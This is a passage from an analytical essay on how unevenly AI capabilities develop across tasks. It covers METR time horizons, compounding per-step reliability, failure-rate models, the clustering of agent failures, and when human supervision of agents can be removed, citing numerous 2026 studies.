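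The same proportional increase in task length may also represent a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use has a similar flat stretch, a model that starts to succeed at two-minute tasks could soon manage half-hour ones, and part of the gap would close quickly. However, Fithian's curve comes from software tasks, and the flat stretch could be in a different place for other work.

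Ability is also uneven within software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore describes a 50% success rate as falling between always completing half the tasks and having an even chance at each one. Across all economically valuable tasks, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude.

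METR's comparison probably favours domains with fast progress, because its benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. The benchmarks also hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. With so few lagging domains in the data, METR couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

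### A way to measure jaggedness

Comparing time horizons requires knowing how long people take. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing models with human scores instead. The comparison can cover cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks for which people actually use models. For each one, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. It is capped at a limit such as 3 so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't dominate.

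Together, these numbers form a jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index. The index measures how much the model's standing relative to people varies from task to task. It is zero if the model is above or below people by the same amount on every task. A model that shares the usual human strengths and weaknesses therefore counts as smooth.

The researchers illustrate this with two Gemini models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the first version of ARC-AGI.

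| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score, out of 15 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Standard deviations above the human average | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzle score | 41% | 75% |
| Standard deviations above the human average | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model did better on both tests, and its performance was smoother because it improved most where the older model was weak. With only two tests, this comparison illustrates the method and doesn't support a conclusion about Gemini. The human baselines also come from different groups, since the one for mathematics comes from expert competitors.

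The tests' upper limits cause another problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 points in mathematics, so a later model could gain at most another half a standard deviation there. Puzzle scores had far more room to rise, so part of the fall in the index was almost inevitable. Even perfect scores on both tests would give an index of about 0.47, because people's scores are distributed differently on the two. Researchers who want to know whether gaps are closing need tests that leave room for improvement even in the strongest skills.

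The index also can't show whether a model has one ability or several. In the invented example, a single ability produces a very uneven profile when only some domains have crossed the threshold, and a smooth one once all of them have. A falling index could reflect either a general factor or separate efforts to fix each weakness.

### METR's harder tasks and tests of judgment

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues therefore used new tasks for their November 2026 report that would take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones.

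On the harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They were also improving at work that is hard to score.

The growth rate is probably more trustworthy than the exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have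 given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the growth rate, and the data could not rule this out.

Models did worse than people on two tasks that depended on judgment. In the first, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. This is close to the work of a senior researcher, who has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a result might mislead. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

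The first result looks less bleak when compared with a year earlier. METR rated the earlier designs "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the report that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth running. Either way, models improved from plainly inadequate to marginal in a year, which is substantial progress for work that no program can score.

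This progress still cannot be measured on the same scale as the 27-hour horizon. Estimating a doubling time requires many tasks of different lengths and a clear standard of success, but the judgment results are a few broad grades from expert readers. In the worked example's terms, a domain that has just reached the bar could be halfway up a steep curve and become reliable within months, or on a shallow one and take years. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

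### Where Claude Fable 5.2 falls short

Accounts from individual users are less systematic than METR's tests, but they can show what the remaining weaknesses look like. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The gaps are harder to describe now that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem.

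In one test, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games, all on the first attempt.

Fable also did well at first when asked to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before cities put them out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped before any customers paid, because he worried that the business would take their money without delivering something good. The experiment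 therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but it didn't test whether Fable can run one.

Fable's clearest weakness appeared when Mollick asked it for an engaging website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and neither Mollick nor other AI models found a major error, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, Fable made a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells. It also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. Fable noticed none of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes of being told.

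Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's judgment, a difference in taste or his own instructions. A human designer given the same short brief might also have got the tone wrong, but Mollick didn't hire one to compare. The pattern still matters for software because a program could pass every test and be as unpleasant to use as the first version of the course. If a model can fix such faults quickly but can't find them, a person still has to look at the work and say what is wrong with it.

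### Whether the gaps are closing

Computer use is the best-documented case of a lagging domain that later narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people scored about 73% on OSWorld and took 112 seconds on a typical task, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. By February 2026, the scores Amodei cited had reached 65% to 70%, close to the human level. It is less clear whether computer use gained on coding, because success at two-minute tasks doesn't show how well models handle an afternoon of work across several programs, and coding was improving too.

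Margondai and colleagues find the same improvement elsewhere. GAIA is a set of questions that people find simple but that require several steps and tools. In 2023, people scored 92% on it and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Agents have since improved greatly. There has been less progress on physical tasks. The paper cites the 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

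Other evidence suggests that the leading domains have pulled further ahead. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on a version of WeirdML in which models had no outside tools, although there was too little earlier data to be confident. If AI kept improving at its old pace on work that is harder to check while its progress in coding accelerated, the gap would have widened.

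AI agents perform very unevenly on everyday work inside AI companies, which is a tougher test than most benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Coding is the standard example of verifiable work, yet it had the weaker result, so a domain is a poor guide to how easy its tasks are. Code that must work in a large, fast-changing system may be much harder to check than a benchmark problem.

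Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) argues that models' performance on AI companies' own work is falling behind their performance on benchmarks. He estimated models' METR horizons at 80% success from their scores on Epoch AI's index, then compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's in-house horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the estimates implied.

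At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals a delay of about 18 months, close to Todd's view that hard-to-check work is only a couple of years behind. But the delay stays at 18 months only if AI improves as fast at in-house work as it does at METR's tasks. If Naam is right that it improves more slowly at in-house work, the delay grows each month.

His numbers are too uncertain to establish that. The longer horizons are extrapolated from an index, and some of the company's tasks may have been impossible. If a tenth of them were, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look much shorter. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend. Impossible tasks would affect the growth rate less if their share stayed the same, so the best way to find out whether the delay is growing would be to measure repeatedly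 on a stable mix of company work.

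## How gradual gains in reliability can produce a sudden change in usefulness

A job with many steps can fail at any one of them, so a small gain in reliability on each step can make the whole job succeed much more often. The threshold picture uses this effect to explain how steady progress could turn a model that needs constant supervision into one that can work alone.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent has to complete n steps, all of them must succeed, and its chance of success on each is p, whatever happened on the steps before. The chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all of them is

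chance of finishing the job = p^n

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If reliability per step rose from 99% to 99.9%, someone who tested only single steps would hardly notice. Yet a 100-step job would go from failing most of the time to succeeding nine times in ten.

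The change looks less abrupt when measured by the error rate, 1 − p, which has to fall by a factor of ten to produce it. For a long job to go from 10% success to 90%, the error rate must fall by a factor of about 22, or roughly four and a half halvings. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. If errors halve equally often, the improvement takes about 16 months. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for earlier models, it takes more than two and a half years.

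A 1,000-step job makes the same transition as quickly as a 100-step job, but starts a year later at the current pace because it needs an error rate ten times lower. Since errors compound, each length of job has its own reliability threshold, and AI reaches the threshold for short jobs well before the one for long jobs. Compounding doesn't explain why many kinds of work would become automatable together, unless progress is so fast that the delays between them hardly matter.

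### Ord's constant failure rate

Real tasks don't come with a count of their steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in every minute that the work would take a person. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so each agent has a half-life, and this is simply its 50% time horizon. If h is that horizon, then

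chance of finishing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If h is the horizon at 50% success, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5), which gives the figures below. The delays show how much later agents would reach a given task length at the higher success rate than at 50%.

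| Success required | Share of the 50% horizon | Prediction for GPT-5 | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 h 17 min | – | – |
| 80% | 0.322 | 44 min | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 21 min | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 2 min | 3.6 years | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 12 seconds | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |

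Ord's paper lists the horizons for 99% and 99.9% success as both being 1/70 of the 50% horizon, but his formula gives about 1/700 for 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability takes another two years at the older pace and one year at the current one. If a company needs 99.9% success before it stops supervising an agent, the 50% horizon reaches the length of the company's tasks years before the 99.9% horizon does.

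METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 80% success as 25 minutes, below the 44 minutes predicted by Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate. This result alone can't refute the formula, because the 95% confidence interval, quoted in a LessWrong thread by tdko, runs from 8 to 65 minutes and so includes the prediction. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula makes them only about three times shorter, which means agents fail more often on short tasks than it implies.

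Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the formula:

chance of finishing a task of length t = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the formula gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, which is close to METR's figure. It also gives a 99% horizon of seven seconds, down from two minutes with k = 1.

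The data can't confirm predictions this far from the middle of the curve. METR's formula fits slightly better than Hamilton's, yet Ord reports that its 99% horizon is 20 times longer. At the current pace, horizons take about 16 months to grow that much. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does expect horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar speed. One of the time-horizon work's main authors wrote in a METR note (2026) that many people overstate how precise even the 50% measurements are.

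### Agents that repair their mistakes

The compounding formula treats every error as final, but a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls tenfold, from 1% per step to 0.1%, and its chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%.

Noticing mistakes is useful in nearly every kind of long task, so a model that got much better at it could improve at many of them at once. This is one of the better arguments for a general threshold, but an agent can notice a mistake only if something reveals it. A failed test reveals a mistake in code, but an agent that has misunderstood what a customer wants gets no comparable signal.

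In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI models at correcting their earlier mistakes. Another explanation he gave is that the data combine people of different ability, and the strongest may have completed most of the long tasks.

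Agents' mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, and a long task can be harder from its first step. Zhao (2026) tested the second possibility in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, using chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the latest result by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Some chains had 24 steps, while others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Across 100 chains with eight attempts each, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts at the short version and 72% at the long one.

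The effect appeared in three more experiments on new chains. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower when the chain continued to step 96. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) for Qwen. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result at step 24 and asked for the rest as a separate task, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain.

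So p in the compounding formula can fall as n rises, which makes long jobs even less likely to succeed than the table suggests. Splitting the job restores accuracy, but only if someone can supply a correct intermediate result. The experiments tested small models doing arithmetic without tools, and an agent that can write and run a program would have little difficulty with the chains. The results are evidence that the formula can be wrong, but weaker evidence of how wrong it is for software work.

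### Whether failures cluster in particular tasks

An agent that completes half its tasks may have an even chance at each one, which makes it unreliable in the ordinary sense. It may instead always complete the same half, in which case it lacks the ability to do the rest, and making it more consistent would not help.

Clustering is another possible explanation for Hamilton's falling failure rates. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. The agent completes 93% of easy one-hour tasks and 2% of hard ones, for an average of 47%. For two-hour tasks, the figures are 87% and almost zero, for an average of 44%. With a single constant failure rate, the two-hour average would be 47% squared, or only 22%. The combined results therefore make the agent appear less likely to fail the longer it works, even though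 its failure rate on each task is constant.

Zhao proves that this ambiguity affects every METR-style curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its curve could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates. Telling the explanations apart requires other data, and repeated attempts at the same task are the most useful.

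An agent's successes and failures cluster heavily by task. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian find that an agent's repeated attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time. If task length alone determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent, the figure would be about 60%. GPT-5 shows the same pattern, failing every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

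Another analysis, cited by Zhao, estimated how much shorter a task must be for an agent to have an even chance of completing it four times in a row, rather than just once. On Ord's original model it must be four times shorter, because four attempts carry the same risk as one task four times as long. If agents either always or never completed a given task, it wouldn't have to be shorter at all. In METR's data the tasks had to be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so some failures happen by chance and others recur on every attempt.

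Zhao also used repeated attempts to check whether failure rates fall during a task, as Ord now believes, and found no evidence that they do. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rates rise. But this reading assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, and the arithmetic experiments contradicted that assumption.

A company gains less from retrying when an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks. If an agent fails at random half the time, five attempts and a dependable check will produce a good result 97% of the time. If its failures follow GPT-5's pattern, no number of attempts will complete more than about two thirds of the tasks. Someone or something must also pick out the successful attempt, so retrying helps most with work that can be verified. Code with good tests can therefore reach a high standard of reliability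 earlier than a design document, even if the agent makes mistakes equally often on both.

The 80% horizon also depends on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are roughly ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length and about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's figure is 42 minutes. The choice of definition matters to anyone deciding what to delegate today, but the analysis finds that it shifts forecasts by no more than about a year, because it changes the horizon's length but not its growth rate.

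### Consistency from one run to the next

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 general-assistant tasks in GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

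Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed before. They usually took similar kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Most coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

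Part of the apparent conflict between these results and the steep rise in METR's horizons comes from how consistency is defined. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it for each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the agent's success rate. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds at each task 10% of the time gets the same score, 0.64, as one that succeeds 90% of the time. If a model goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.

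This definition suits the researchers' purpose of separating reliability from ability. But a company automating work mostly cares how often an agent succeeds, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is far better than one that succeeds 10% of the time. The flat trend therefore suggests that agents' remaining failures are still hard to anticipate, but it is only weak evidence that agents are no closer to working alone.

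An agent that knew when it was likely to fail could hand those tasks to a person and do the rest by itself. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are much better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and a person still has to check all its work to find the fifth that is wrong. Models got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

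### The threshold argument in chess, transport and code

The same argument applies beyond reliability. Skill, for example, can rise slowly while the answer to a practical question, such as whether a system can replace a person, changes quickly. Defenders of the threshold picture often cite Andy Jones's examples. Engines improved steadily for two centuries after 1700, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Steady gains in computer chess took machines from usually losing to grandmasters to usually beating them. At Anthropic, where Jones works, a model could answer some of the questions that new employees used to ask him, and six months later 80% of those questions had stopped coming.

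Coding agents are the most recent example. On this account, they went from somewhat useful to revolutionary in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, although each model improved only incrementally on the last. Horizons double about every four months, so they doubled a little over twice in that period. On Ord's constant-rate model, two doublings raise the success rate on a given task from 25% to 71%, which could easily make an agent feel like a different kind of tool.

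The chess example is less sudden than it sounds, since at the stated pace the reversal takes about 15 years, not ten. If one player's rating is d points higher, the Elo formula gives that player's expected score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A score of 90% requires a lead of 382 points. Ten years at 50 points a year turn that lead into a deficit of 118, at which the grandmaster still scores about 34%. Either the programs improved faster than 50 points a year in that period or the percentages are too dramatic. Jones's account covers some 40 years of steady progress, so a change that took 15 of them occupied more than a third of the time.

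Engines also replaced horses in stages. Railways replaced stagecoaches about a century before tractors replaced most farm horses. Each use had its own requirements for cost, size and power, and engines met them at different times. The total number of horses doesn't show this sequence because so many of them worked on farms. The number of software jobs could follow the same pattern, changing little while AI takes over small parts of the work, then dropping when AI can do the most common part.

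The argument also depends on different abilities becoming good enough at about the same time. Its defenders expect this because the abilities all improve with general intelligence. They add that if one ability lags, the others will be highly developed by the time it catches up, so the last improvement will have a large effect. That is plausible, but we can't tell from it how long the lag will last. A shared cause can still leave delays of several years, as in the example of one ability and three kinds of work.

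### Jumps that depend on the measure

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did far better. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do simple arithmetic, but larger versions were much better at it. They called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models.

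Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from how researchers scored the answers. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the score is roughly p^5, where p is the chance of getting each digit right. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became smooth and much easier to predict. More than 92% of the apparent jumps they examined in a large collection of benchmarks occurred under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit.

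This shows that a jump in scores needn't reflect a jump in the underlying ability, but the jump can still matter. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, even if the other digits are right. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore often closer to what a customer needs, though partial credit is more useful for predicting when an ability will arrive. The dispute supports the threshold picture's claim that usefulness can change suddenly, but counts against the idea that thresholds must arrive without warning.

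The choice of measure affects time horizons as well. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% reliability standard with the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. For the same models and results over the same period, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual one doubled every 6.8 months. Reliability falls as tasks get longer for both models and people, and the new horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way. The faster doubling therefore doesn't mean that the models were improving faster.

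### Removing the supervisor

The most important threshold for automation may be the point where people stop checking the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job takes an engineer ten hours, checking an agent's attempt takes two, and the engineer starts from scratch if the attempt has failed. If the agent's success rate is s, the engineer spends an average of 2 + 10 × (1 − s) hours. An agent that succeeds less than 20% of the time makes the job slower. The average is seven hours at a 50% success rate, three at 90%, and just over two at 99%.

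Raising reliability from 90% to 99% cuts the number of failed jobs to a tenth but saves the engineer less than an hour per job. If 99% is good enough to stop checking, however, the remaining two hours of checking disappear too, and the number of available engineers no longer limits the number of jobs. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. They argue that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because a programmer reviews their suggestions.

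How reliable an agent must be to work unsupervised depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A broken page on an internal website may be acceptable in exchange for fast work, but a deleted customer database is not. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Companies can therefore stop supervising some work long before the rest, even if they use a single agent that makes errors at the same rate on all of it.

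Driverless cars are the clearest example of such a threshold. A taxi company has to pay a safety driver however rarely the car needs help, so it saves that wage only once the car can drive without one. Waymo has crossed this threshold separately in different cities and on different types of road. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, but it did not take passengers on freeways until late 2025.

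Waymo has also had to withdraw some driverless service after introducing it. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. Waymo has found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

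Waymo's excellent average record was therefore not enough to keep its cars on every type of road. Their failures clustered in an unusual situation, so the company withdrew them from the roads where it had arisen. This worked because a freeway is easy to identify in advance. Software work has some clear boundaries too, such as the one between a test system and the system customers use, but a request for a small change may turn out to affect half the program. Companies can remove supervision piece by piece, much as Waymo removed its drivers, if they can tell safe work from risky work beforehand. Otherwise, they have to keep checking all of the agent's work until it is reliable enough for the hardest case.

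## How sharply success falls as tasks get longer

How suddenly AI takes over a kind of work depends partly on how much worse it does at long tasks than at short ones. The success–duration slope measures this as the fall in the log-odds of success when a task takes a human ten times as long.

Suppose a model succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks. If the slope is 4, it succeeds at 98% of six-minute tasks and only 2% of ten-hour tasks. A new model with a time horizon ten times longer raises success from 50% to 98% on one-hour tasks and from 2% to 50% on ten-hour tasks, but hardly changes it on six-minute or 100-hour tasks. If the slope is 0.25, the old model succeeds at 56% of six-minute tasks and 44% of ten-hour tasks, and the new model does about six percentage points better at all of these lengths.

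In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call the steep pattern "crashing waves" and the gentle one "rising tides". Neither pattern exactly fits one side of the dispute. With crashing waves, AI improves suddenly, but only on tasks of a certain length. With rising tides, it improves on many tasks at once, but slowly. The threshold picture hasn't an exact match in either pattern because it requires improvement that is both sudden and broad.

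### METR's timed software tasks

The main evidence that success falls steeply as tasks get longer comes from a METR study by Kwa and colleagues, which used 170 tasks from three sets. Sixty-six are single steps in software work, such as choosing which file probably contains a password, and take people up to 30 seconds. Another 97 take people between a minute and 30 hours and mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

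The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts distort less than the ordinary one. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the length themselves. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

log-odds of success = slope × log₁₀(time horizon / task length)

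GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes. From the first to the second, the log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1.39 while task length shrinks by a factor of 5.5, or 0.74 of a tenfold step on a log scale. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 0.74, or about 1.9. (METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which makes the same slope 2.3 times smaller.) The 2025 study covered only models older than GPT-5. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 1.8 and 2.3.

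Even this "steep" curve falls fairly gradually. It gives GPT-5 a 90% chance of success on nine-minute tasks and a 10% chance on 34-hour tasks, which are more than 200 times longer.

The slope is also hard to measure precisely, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, which implies that the slope rose from about 1.4 to just over 2. METR also found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than fitting a separate slope for each, so the apparent differences in slope between models may be mostly noise.

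The curve is least certain for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and had to guess how long many of them take humans. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Workers' ratings of everyday tasks

Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech tested a much wider range of work. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where AI might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed for the task. The team collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

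People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that a scenario was realistic, rated answers from five models and estimated how long the task would take a person. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 out of 9 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. The final set contains 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 tasks.

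Workers accepted 60% of the answers. They rated about half as at least equal to an average worker's and 27% as better. Acceptance fell slowly as tasks got longer, with a slope of 0.27, and the slope was no steeper when answers had to meet a higher standard.

Computer and mathematical work had almost the same slope, 0.29. About half of the 22 occupation groups had slopes between 0.14 and 0.39, and the rest had slopes indistinguishable from zero. Success rates were also fairly similar across groups, from 49.8% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair.

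On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 0.35 in log-odds a year. Success on shorter and longer tasks rose at a similar pace, and newer models improved by about as much in most occupations. At this rate, law is a little over two years behind installation and repair. METR's comparison of domains gave a similar delay for computer use, even though the gap in time horizons was about a hundredfold.

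Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on length. For work as good as an average person's, the range is 85% to 96%. They treat these figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. There is little sign of a slowdown so far in METR's data. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons there now double every 3.6 months.

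### From slopes to years

To compare the studies, Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got 1.08, four times their own. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length, it would succeed at 53% of tasks ten times longer with MIT's slope and 34% with METR's.

The slope of 1.08 must be per tenfold increase in task length, like MIT's, because on METR's natural-logarithm scale it would make 50% horizons only 3.6 times as long as 80% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap. But 1.08 is still well below GPT-5's slope of 1.9, probably because it combines models with very different abilities.

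Combining models with different horizons flattens the curve. For example, two models could both have a slope of 1.9 but horizons of 10 minutes and 1,000 minutes. On 10-minute tasks, they would succeed 50% and 98% of the time, for an average of 74%. On 1,000-minute tasks, they would succeed 2% and 50% of the time, for an average of 26%. A curve through the two averages has a slope of 1.04.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model separately and found that few were much steeper, so pooling the models doesn't explain why MIT's slope is so gentle. For individual models, the gap between the studies is therefore closer to sevenfold than fourfold.

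How quickly success rises on a given task depends on both the slope and the growth of the horizon. Each doubling of the horizon is 0.301 of a tenfold step, so

yearly gain in log-odds = slope × 0.301 × 12 / doubling time in months

Going from 10% success to 90% requires a gain of 4.4.

| Slope | Doubling time | Yearly gain in log-odds | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (MIT) | 2.7 months | 0.36 | 12 years |
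| 1.08 (METR, models pooled) | 3.6 months | 1.08 | 4 years |
| 1.9 (METR, GPT-5) | 3.6 months | 1.9 | 2.3 years |
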